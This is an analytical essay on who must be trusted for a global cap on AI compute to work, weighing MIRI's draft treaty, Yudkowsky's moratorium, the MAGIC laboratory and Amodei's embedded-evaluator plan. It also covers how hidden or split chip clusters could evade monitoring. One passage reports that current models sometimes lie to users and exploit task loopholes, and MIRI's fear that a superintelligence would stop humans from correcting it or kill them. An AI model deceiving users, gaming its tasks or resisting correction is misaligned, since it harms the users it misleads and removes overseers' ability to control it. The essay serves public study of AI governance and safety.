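# Who must be trusted for a global limit on AI computing power to work

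## What a global compute restriction asks people to trust

A global compute restriction is a rule, applied in every country, that bans or caps large clusters of AI chips or the large training runs done on them. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems, and an AI chip is a processor built for AI calculations, such as a graphics processor (GPU). Most people who propose such a rule fear that developers will build an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. Some back a limit for other reasons, such as misuse of AI or mass unemployment. Whether the rule works depends on how several groups behave once it applies, including companies that keep some of their chips, officials with new powers, rival states with closed military sites, and the inspectors and engineers who monitor compliance.

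No global compute restriction is in force, and Trager sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI (*Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, 2026, the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay dated 3 December). The two governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but in November President Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

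### Why chips are the point of control

Training creates or changes a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a single cluster of a few GPUs, connected so that they can work on one task, can run it afterwards. The weights of the top openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

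A government that wants to stop a dangerous model has its best chance before training ends, because afterwards it would have to watch every small cluster able to run a copy. Deleting the model would not solve the problem either, because, as Barnett points out, nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

Chips are also easier to track than code or ideas, because so few firms can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, describes the supply chain. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and probably only two or three plants run the process that most of these chips need.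 Two or three companies dominate the production of the specialized fast memory. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint, adds that ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors, and that ASML's machines travel in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

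Barnett considers chips that buyers already own much harder to track than new production, and smugglers have moved some of them without records. China also has the beginnings of its own chip supply chain. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents (one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip) is hard to hide, since its buildings and power use are visible from outside. They think intelligence services could probably find one of 10,000, are unsure about one of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. These are guesses by people who want a restriction to be feasible, but it is hard to dispute that the smaller the clusters that matter, the more a government has to rely on trust.

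### Limits on clusters and limits on training runs

A restriction can limit the amount of hardware in one place or the total computation used to train a model. That total is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The MIRI draft sets two main thresholds for training runs. It requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP and bans those above 10^24. Several well-known models of 2025 took somewhat more than 10^24 FLOP to train; DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24.

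Simple arithmetic connects the two kinds of limit:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip)

The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without oversight. At an optimistic working rate of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, 16 of them reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years, so an unmonitored cluster of this size is too slow to be of much use for forbidden training. At the same rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips passes 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. An inspector who counts the chips in such a building learns almost nothing about whether the operator is obeying a limit on training, so somebody has to know what the chips are doing.

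The choice between the two limits is therefore also a choice about trust. If governments shut down every large cluster, an inspector only has to confirm that the machines are off or gone, and a state that wanted to break out (to build the forbidden system before others could stop it) would first have to rebuild its hardware. Scher and colleagues say this might take a decade or more if the chip factories closed too. But people would lose services they already use. A limit on training runs keeps those services going, but it leaves operators with thousands of working chips that they could use for other purposes.

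The researchers writing in Mint propose applying the limit earlier, at production. Factories would stop making chips that can train models and make only chips suited to inference on approved models, some with a model's weights fixed in the circuits. Owners would phase out their older chips. The limit would then depend less on operators' honesty and more on the honesty of chip designers and factories, and on the judgement of whoever approves the models.

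None of these numbers can stay fixed for long, since researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of between three and sixty each year. At the lowest estimate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years; at the highest, it would do so in just over one. The MIRI draft would restrict the research that produces these efficiency gains. It would also let the head of its international technical body change the thresholds immediately when delay would be dangerous. Such a change would stand for thirty days, after which the governing council must agree to it. This power is sensible on technical grounds, but it means that states joining the agreement accept a limit that other people can tighten.

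### What counts as a trust assumption

A trust assumption is a claim about how some party will behave that must be true for the restriction to work, or to work without grave harm. People often use the word "trust" for several different things. Suppose that a data centre operator promises to train no new models. An observer who believes that the operator means it trusts the operator's intentions. The observer may also trust the operator's competence, believing that it can keep the promise because its staff would notice an intruder or a disloyal engineer using the chips at night. Even an entirely sincere company may lack that competence. An observer who relies on checks expects to discover a breach in time to respond, whatever the operator intended.

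The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, relies almost entirely on the companies' intentions. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a writer who negotiated security agreements for the US committee on foreign investment notes that the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" adopt certain controls. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, and open to monitoring and enforcement, so an official can sign one without trusting the company's intentions.

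Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that states can deal with each other without trust if they have shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The START treaties are a precedent, since Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. Barnett also cites the treaties, but he thinks the powers need some minimum of trust before they will agree to verification at all. The two views are more compatible than they appear. Verification can replace belief in a rival's good intentions, but both sides still have to trust that the inspectors are competent and the instruments accurate.

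MIRI's proposal could last for decades, so anyone who accepts it is also trusting future officials and company heads.

Five relations carry most of the weight.

| Who has to be trusted | What has to be true | What fails if the trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, with the access they keep | They run only permitted work on their chips and keep models from leaking | A company trains a forbidden model on permitted hardware, or a copy gets out and runs on a few chips anywhere |
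| Governments, towards their own citizens | They use registers, searches and shutdown orders only to enforce the limit | The limit may hold, but officials use its tools to watch critics, favour certain firms or entrench themselves |
| Governments, towards one another, including their militaries | Each declares all its large clusters and runs no secret programme | One state builds the forbidden system while the others hold back |
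| The international body and its inspectors | They are able, even-handed and discreet | They miss a violation, accuse an innocent state, or pass on commercial and military secrets |
| The monitoring equipment and those who control it | Its readings are true, and nobody misuses its access or its off switch | Forbidden training looks like permitted work, or one party spies on another's chips or disables them |

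Evidence that a government meets one half of the definition may not show that it meets the other. A government could enforce the limit perfectly well while abusing its powers at home, or respect its citizens while hiding a computing cluster on an air base.

### One data centre under the rule

A company might own a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents in a country that has joined an agreement like the MIRI draft.

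The government has 120 days to find the site and register its location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect. It must update the entry at least every 90 days. Other governments can probably see the company's building from space, so they mainly have to trust this government to leave nothing out of the register. The company also has to trust its own government, since officials now hold a list of its most valuable property and the power to act on it. That power need not come from a new law. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, recount how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make the AI company Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and how informal talks ended the suspension within weeks. They cite legal scholars who consider this way of governing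 less transparent and less accountable than statute.

Inspectors may work inside the data centre, monitoring it with cameras and metering its power supply and network. The company has to trust them with its trade secrets, and everyone else has to trust them to notice and report violations. The inspectors answer to a technical body, but the United States and China, which at first are the only members of the governing council, can each veto that body's decisions. The owner of a data centre in Brazil, for example, therefore has to trust both governments as well as the inspectors.

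The company may then keep running old models. It declares what the chips are doing, and the technical body can rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. The relationship with the developer matters most at this stage, because 28 hours of undetected training would be enough to exceed the limit. A company could also try to copy a model's weights out of secure hardware, which Barnett thinks would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief. The equipment has to detect these violations, so the people who design and maintain it need to be as reliable as the people they watch. The draft also allows for devices that would let the council switch chips off remotely, which would help against cheating but would alarm any state that doubts the council.

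To train a new model with more than 10^22 FLOP, the company must first hand over its code and data and get written approval from inspectors representing both the United States and China. It may not train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP unless the technical body grants an exemption, for example for medical technology. If the body decides that it can no longer tell permitted work from forbidden work, the chips are switched off and inspectors confirm that they stay off.

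Under the draft, foreign inspectors would have less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and verification would rely more on automated methods. Rivals would therefore have the poorest view of the buildings that worry them most. Even a government that complies would have to convince others of it without revealing its secrets. A rival that suspects a violation can seek a challenge inspection, which is a visit to the site at short notice, and the host then has to decide how much to show.

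### Four answers to the question of whom to trust

Supporters of a ban with no exceptions, such as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a 2023 essay, don't trust any company or military to exceed the limit safely. The draft by his colleagues at MIRI is nearly as strict, but it allows supervised exemptions for uses that its technical body judges safe. Supporters of exemptions would let approved developers exceed the limit under supervision, because they think some developers are careful enough to use that access well. Opponents of central enforcement fear the governments that would enforce the limit at least as much as the developers who would be subject to it. Advocates of verification, including Wagman, expect that good enough checks would let rivals keep to a limit without trusting each other.

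## The case for a ban with no exceptions

Yudkowsky's essay appeared in TIME magazine in 2023, shortly after an open letter had asked AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, which he thought was far too short. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first ideas of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and he wrote that making superhuman AI safe, in the sense that it would not kill practically everyone, could easily take half as long. He also expected researchers to get only one attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

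He asked for a worldwide moratorium with no end date. Governments would shut down all large GPU clusters and all large training runs, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. The rule would bind governments and militaries as well as companies.

Yudkowsky's passage on the use of force drew heavy criticism. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, he wanted member states to be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, and to fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium. He also wanted nuclear-armed members to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was needed to stop large training runs. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. He later explained that he had meant conventional strikes, which he would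 support even against a nuclear-armed country.

### Why it would not matter who builds it

Yudkowsky would allow no exceptions to the moratorium, for two independent reasons. He believes that a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, so nobody could safely be exempt. He also wants rivals to see that no country is using the moratorium to get ahead.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, argues that anyone who builds superintelligence with methods remotely like today's will cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues summarise the reasoning. An automated training process sets the hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights from which a modern AI's behaviour emerges, so engineers do not write that behaviour line by line. Researchers can sometimes link a feature of the weights to certain inputs or outputs,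 but they cannot say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or edit the weights to give it a goal they have chosen. Current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it.

People can recover from such failures while the models are weak. MIRI fears that a much more capable model with the wrong goals would stop humans from correcting it. It might kill them to keep them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

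If this is right, a developer's good character gives very little protection, because even a careful company could not see what goals its training had produced. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, including any international standards body, knows how to make advanced AI share human values. An official who licensed a superintelligence project would therefore be vouching for something they could not check. This is the strongest part of the case, because neither better motives nor public ownership would supply the missing knowledge.

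Scher and colleagues also reject carrying on for now and stopping later. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so governments might stop too late. Once such a model exists, governments would have to police inference as well as training. They also doubt that companies can rely on early AI systems to solve the safety problem, as some hope to. Those systems may not be capable enough, and any that are might already be dangerous.

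The likelihood of catastrophe is disputed. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10 percent, and they argue that even this would justify a halt. That seems a reasonable argument for a halt, but a weaker one for a halt without exceptions. If disaster is nearly certain whoever builds the system, exempting the most careful developer gains nothing. But if the average risk is 10 percent, a careful developer might run a much smaller risk than a careless one, which would make it worth trying to tell them apart.

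The estimate matters even more for the use of force. Suppose an airstrike on a nuclear-armed state's data centre carried a 5 percent risk of nuclear war. A leader who was 95 percent sure the data centre would otherwise cause human extinction would order the strike. A leader who put the risk of extinction at 1 percent probably would not, even though extinction is worse than a war that leaves survivors.

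### What a rival has to see

Yudkowsky's other reason is that exemptions would create distrust between countries, which would be a problem even if superintelligence were less deadly than he believes. If the United States stopped its companies but let its military continue, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the military project was as limited as American officials claimed. They would probably assume it was not and start their own. Exemptions would also make it hard again to tell permitted work from forbidden work, a problem that a ban on every large cluster avoids.

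Yudkowsky was willing to consider one exemption, for AI systems that work only on problems in biology and biotechnology, as long as developers did not train them on text from the internet or to the level where they start talking or planning. This is consistent with his argument about lethality, since a system that cannot plan is unlikely to become a superintelligence. But he wanted to keep the rule simple, and would have dropped the exemption at once if it complicated matters at all. It could do so, since a rival would want to check the training data and would have to agree with the developer about what counts as planning.

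A halt by one country, or even two, would not last. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably reach the same level within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues, like Yudkowsky, therefore want a rule that covers every country, including those that never sign it.

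### How MIRI's draft deals with distrust

MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, is less drastic than the essay's proposal because it would let existing chips go on running old models under supervision. In the conference version of July 2026, Scher and colleagues still held that the plan would be technically sufficient if states carried it out today, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. They had judged in August 2025 that existing models could not do much to bring superintelligence closer. The permission to run old models depends on that judgement, which has to be made again for each new generation of models.

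The draft is easiest to understand as a set of responses to particular suspicions. One is that a government caught with a forbidden model will claim its plans for the model were harmless. The draft defines any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

Another worry is that people will train dangerous models on hardware too small for anyone to inspect. The draft addresses this by capping unmonitored hardware at 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues accept that an owner could use these to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level that requires approval, in 7.3 days without anyone noticing. Reaching 10^24 FLOP, the level that the draft bans outright, would take two years. Both times assume chips that use a fast, low-precision number format and run at half their maximum speed. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP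 because they expect models below it to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, and because it leaves some margin for better algorithms.

The margin is smaller for models that already exist. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had openly released the weights of many of them. No government can recall those copies, so the draft limits their further training to 10^23 FLOP. Someone with 16 legal, unmonitored chips, worth $500,000 in total, could reach that limit in about 73 days and then exceed it, and only the law or an informer could stop them.

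An owner might also spread chips over several small sites. Ten sites with 16 chips each would take 73 days to reach 10^24 FLOP if they could work together without losing speed. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, if connections faster than 25 gigabits per second join them, or if they work on the same task over a network. This definition covers chips split across cooperating sites, but an inspector still has to discover that the sites are cooperating.

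Governments are also likely to suspect one another of hiding chips. Scher and colleagues think voluntary declarations would fail because the US and Chinese governments would each assume the other was keeping some back. They estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Each government would therefore have to search its own territory, using methods such as reviewing sales records and interviewing data centre technicians, while foreign inspectors checked the results.

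Scher and colleagues expect the smallest clusters to stay hidden well past the draft's 120-day deadline:

| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | When governments should have found it | Time a cluster at the lower end needs for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| More than 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Between 16 and 100 | Year 2 | 2 years |

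These figures come from Scher and colleagues, and they are consistent with one another except in the bottom row. A cluster of 90 chips could complete a forbidden run in about four months, so its owner could finish several before anyone found the cluster. No single run of that size should be dangerous if the thresholds are right. For the first two years, though, the limit would depend partly on the honesty of universities and small companies.

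Permitted training could also conceal forbidden work, so each new run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors working on site. Either side can refuse a run or demand changes. The inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. They may not remove any data, which gives the developer some protection against spying. Neither government has to rely on the other's inspectors or on those of the international technical body.

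The two governments also verify compliance separately, with their own satellites and intelligence services. The technical body must give them everything it learns, unfiltered, and no member may hide its activities from another's satellites. This is sensible for two powers that do not trust international officials, but it means that a declaration by India or France would go straight to American and Chinese intelligence.

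The last safeguard is individuals who report violations. Even a very secret project needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, and some of them may fear superintelligence. Under the draft, confidentiality agreements would not bind anyone who reported a violation, and member states would have to offer that person and their family asylum and safe travel. Scher and colleagues point to a 1992 US law that provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. They are less sure about cash rewards, which could look like payment for betraying one's country. An engineer who exposed a secret American cluster might well have to start a new life abroad, and it is hard to guess how many would do that.

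### Two governments at the centre

All these arrangements depend on the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. MIRI's earlier plan, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That plan has nearly the same limits on chips and training but spreads decision-making power much more widely.

| Matter | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Scher and colleagues |
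|---|---|---|
| Council members | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Challenge inspection | A majority of the Council approves it | Every Council member must agree |
| Exemption for training above 10^24 FLOP | Two-thirds of the Council must vote for it | The technical body grants it, and any Council member can veto it |
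| New run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The agency reviews it, and 30 days of silence count as approval unless the agency asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Details of declared runs | The agency keeps them to itself unless it finds a violation | The technical body shares them with both governments |
| Amendments | Any member state can block one | The Council adopts them by consensus |

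In the earlier version, every member state votes in a conference that elects ten of the Council's members and sets the budget. In the later one, other states may submit recommendations and the Council may invite some of them to its debates, but they have no vote. The United States and China could together rewrite the agreement for everyone else. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might not be a formal member. Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement for Taiwan, like the one that already lets international inspectors visit its nuclear facilities.

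The argument for the small Council is that it is quicker and more realistic, since no AI agreement can work without these two countries and powerful states will join only if it suits their interests. That is probably true, and it is hard to imagine either government letting fourteen others outvote it on a matter of national survival. But the small Council requires trusting two rivals instead of an international majority, and it works best on questions where they agree.

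The Director-General, who heads the technical body, is less independent than the emergency powers suggest. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can recall them only if both members agree, so either member can protect an official the other wants to remove. The thirty-day emergency changes can also cover the size of cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of forbidden research, but either government could probably cancel a change early, because each can veto the technical body's decisions. Even so, thirty days without permission to operate could be very expensive for a data centre owner in a third country.

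Exemptions are harder to reconcile with the rest of MIRI's argument. Besides medical technology, they can cover self-driving vehicles and safety tests, if the Director-General considers the work safe. Yet Scher and colleagues write that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained, which is why they limit computation and not capability. A model for reading medical scans is easier to judge than a general one, so the two positions may be compatible for narrow systems. But somebody still has to decide whether each system is narrow enough. The veto at least prevents either power from obtaining an exemption that the other regards as a military advantage, which serves Yudkowsky's aim of reassuring rivals, but it doesn't help a third state that distrusts an exemption both powers want.

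MIRI does not want the ban to be permanent. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting it after safety researchers had a record of success over several years, and perhaps once there was a single AI project under global monitoring, but they leave the details open. Officials would then permit a developer to build the system that everyone else had given up, and the world would have to trust both the developer and the officials. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the agreement's powers while the ban was in force, but they think the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule.

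### If China suspected a hidden American cluster

Suppose Chinese intelligence believes that 10,000 H100-equivalents are running in a former aluminium smelter in the United States. The site is missing from the American register. Each H100 draws about 700 watts, so the chips need around 7 megawatts before cooling. A smelter's power lines could supply that without attracting attention.

China first asks the United States for an explanation and informs the Director-General and the Council. The United States has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. Suppose it says the building has nothing to do with AI, and China then requests a challenge inspection. If the Council approved one, the United States would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials could watch it and search vehicles as they left. But the United States and China are the Council's only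 members, and the United States blocks the inspection by voting no.

The United States can also veto Council decisions to declare that a member has broken the agreement, require it to give up hardware or call for sanctions. Under the voting rules in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, eight of the fifteen Council members could have ordered the inspection over American objections. Even then, the United States would have had a say in which inspectors came.

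A permanent veto on inspection matters more than a delay, because a veto would let the training run finish, whereas a quick inspection would probably come in time. Allowing five days for an explanation and one for access would give the smelter's 10,000 chips time for about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1. They would need 12 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and nearly four months to reach 10^26. GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and about 30 models had passed that level by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement.

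China would still have several ways to respond. It could keep watching the site by satellite and compare the American register with sales records and the other material the technical body must share. It could offer asylum to anyone who had worked at the site. Its inspectors could refuse to approve any new American run above 10^22 FLOP, and it could veto every exemption American companies wanted. These measures would hurt the United States, but they would not stop a cluster already ignoring the rules, and the United States could do the same to Chinese developers.

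China could take the matter to the UN Security Council, but the United States has a veto there too. China could also restrict trade, freeze assets and deny visas without the Council's permission.

The draft also permits "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A state may take them as a last resort if it has credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and as soon as security permits, the state must publicly announce what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It may not use them to seize territory or overthrow a government.

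China would not need a Council vote before attacking. It would decide for itself whether its evidence was credible, which would be difficult because a hidden cluster might be breaking intelligence codes or designing aircraft without training any forbidden model. The United States might also have refused the inspection to protect ordinary military secrets, and the draft already gives foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites. The Council reviews the attack afterwards but can condemn it only by consensus, so China could block a finding that its strike was unjustified with the same veto the United States used to block an inspection.

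Scher and colleagues include these powers openly because they think a government that believed a rival was about to build superintelligence would attack anyway. Clear rules might deter cheating and restrain the response. MIRI likewise describes the agreement as a way to avert military conflict by giving states other options first. The precedents Scher and colleagues cite are the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These are less reassuring, because in each case the target was a country without nuclear weapons. Under the draft, members also promise not to retaliate against a justified Protective Action. It is hard to believe that the United States would keep that promise after a Chinese strike on its territory, particularly if the smelter turned out to hold no chips.

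MIRI's best answer to the worry about secret projects is that they should be rare. The two governments would have signed because they believed that superintelligence would kill their own people too, and a leader who believes that would see nothing to gain by building it in secret. The ban is justified by the claim that superintelligence is lethal whoever builds it, but it also depends on presidents and generals believing that claim. Leaders who only half believed it might keep a secret computing cluster as insurance, and would expect their rivals to do the same.

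Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist today. They and MIRI propose building up to one in stages. The United States and China would start by promising not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials, give notice of major training runs, and test verification methods together before accepting binding limits. By the time a dispute like the one over the smelter came up, each side would have some experience of how the other behaves.

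If that experience was bad, China could withdraw. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, destroy its large clusters and chip-making equipment or place them under the Council's control. It would remain exposed to Protective Actions afterwards. These terms would make leaving unattractive for a state that intended to obey them. But North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They mention stronger ways to keep members in, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft. They also accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

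## The case for exempting approved developers

MIRI's plan puts off choosing who may build superintelligence until after the ban. Supporters of exemptions would make that choice at the start, letting one or a few developers keep working at the frontier while everyone else stops or falls behind.

### One laboratory for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an international laboratory that would be the only place legally allowed to train models above a set amount of computation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) They suggested a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the level above which MIRI's draft later banned training. The laboratory would begin by experimenting with the largest models of the day, such as GPT-4, so it would start with more than ten times the training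 computation allowed to anyone else.

Member states would enforce the cap by ordering cloud-computing companies, which rent out chips, to refuse any training run above it. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs for business reasons. Members would also check on each other, and could keep a directory of chips and refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or cheated. Cloud companies can't block runs in a developer's own data centre, so members would have to use the directory to find those runs.

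The United States and China might found the laboratory by treaty with a few other countries, and would have to promise early on that every other country could join. The laboratory would start with narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and could give the results to every member at almost no cost. If it later built safe general-purpose systems, all members would also share the profits, under rules that Hausenloy and colleagues leave open. Many member governments would be unable to inspect the research, so they would have to trust the laboratory's scientists and managers.

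The laboratory's main restraint is that it would have to build provably safe models that match existing ones before it could slowly make them more capable. If it failed to prove a model safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence. It would keep its computers off the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups and monitor how they live. Scientists who revealed classified information could go to prison, and none could take a similar AI job after leaving.

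These measures should work better against thieves than against the laboratory's own managers. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would decide whether a proof of safety was good enough, how member states would vote, or who could close the laboratory. The threat of prison might also silence a scientist who knew that the managers had skipped a step. MIRI's draft, by contrast, protects people who report violations.

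If the laboratory kept to its rule, it might stay near the level of GPT-4 for a very long time, and MAGIC would then differ little in practice from MIRI's ban. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they lack substantial evidence for safer designs and are relying on a theoretical possibility. The danger is that the laboratory would settle for something short of proof, perhaps because a powerful member was impatient.

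Even good safety research could weaken the cap. One approach is to get the same capability from a smaller "black box", a network whose workings nobody understands. If that technique leaked, other developers could apply it to the largest models available and make them far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want the laboratory to vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. They also admit that a single site might be slow at safety research, and suggest that a network of fewer than ten laboratories could be used instead, though that would be somewhat less secure.

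*Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals that also includes MAGIC, says the laboratory would give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI. MAGIC would also be responsible for preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally, so the world's only legal developer would be helping to police its competitors.

### Miotti's treaty and his later call for a prohibition

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty for the cap under which states would ban the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP by both civilians and militaries. Developers working between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they followed safety rules, which might include security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. States would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computation they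 used.

No article of the treaty exempts a laboratory. The parties promise only to negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would verify compliance and study very powerful AI systems to learn how to control them. Miotti calls MAGIC a promising proposal, so he may have meant the agency to work above the cap, but governments would have to decide that later. The agency could also lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. It would be judging its own research, although member states would review the thresholds at a yearly conference.

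In 2023 Miotti and his co-authors described their aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". By June 2026 he was running ControlAI, a non-profit, and he wrote in Persuasion that an international prohibition on superintelligence was the only solution. He saw no technical way for people to keep control of AIs vastly smarter than themselves, and he did not mention exempting any laboratory.

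Miotti's position has changed, at least in emphasis. But his treaty already banned superintelligence in 2023, and he may have left the laboratory out of the article because it was short and meant for general readers. Anyone persuaded by the article would probably expect less from such a laboratory, since he now gives little reason to think it would succeed soon.

### Companies with outsiders inside them

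The best-known plan for letting companies continue comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked AI companies to slow the improvement of their models without halting training, so that they have time to make each model safe and outsiders have time to confirm it. He does not propose a compute cap, but he does support keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. To a Chinese developer, the combination would look much like a compute restriction with an exemption for American companies.

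Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They would check that the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic's safety reports already run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states as far as they could verify compliance.

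Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI backed Amodei's call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back new capabilities from release, an approach that would not restrict training.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six researchers from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) sets out the terms. Employees may talk to the six as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged matters and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can make METR redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance but cannot veto publication,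 and METR may say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified. No other evaluator has this much access so far. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, needs the company's approval to publish anything.

Suppose Anthropic had accepted a limit of 10^26 FLOP on each training run, and one of the six evaluators noticed a run on course to exceed it. METR could estimate the total from the number of chips and the hours they had run, without knowing the model's architecture, and then publish the finding. But the announced terms give METR no power to stop the run, and Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement, since it is voluntary. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners regulators station in large banks, but bank examiners can call on a regulator's legal powers.

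The comparison also makes the staffing look more adequate than it is. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners and says that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, though he would still rather have them than not. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but thinks that companies are withholding some of the promised access to protect their intellectual property.

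Trade secrets also limited a separate METR study of how fast Anthropic develops its AI, which appeared in November. Anthropic supplied internal data but redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may well be right, but then everyone else has to trust the evaluators about the research that matters most.

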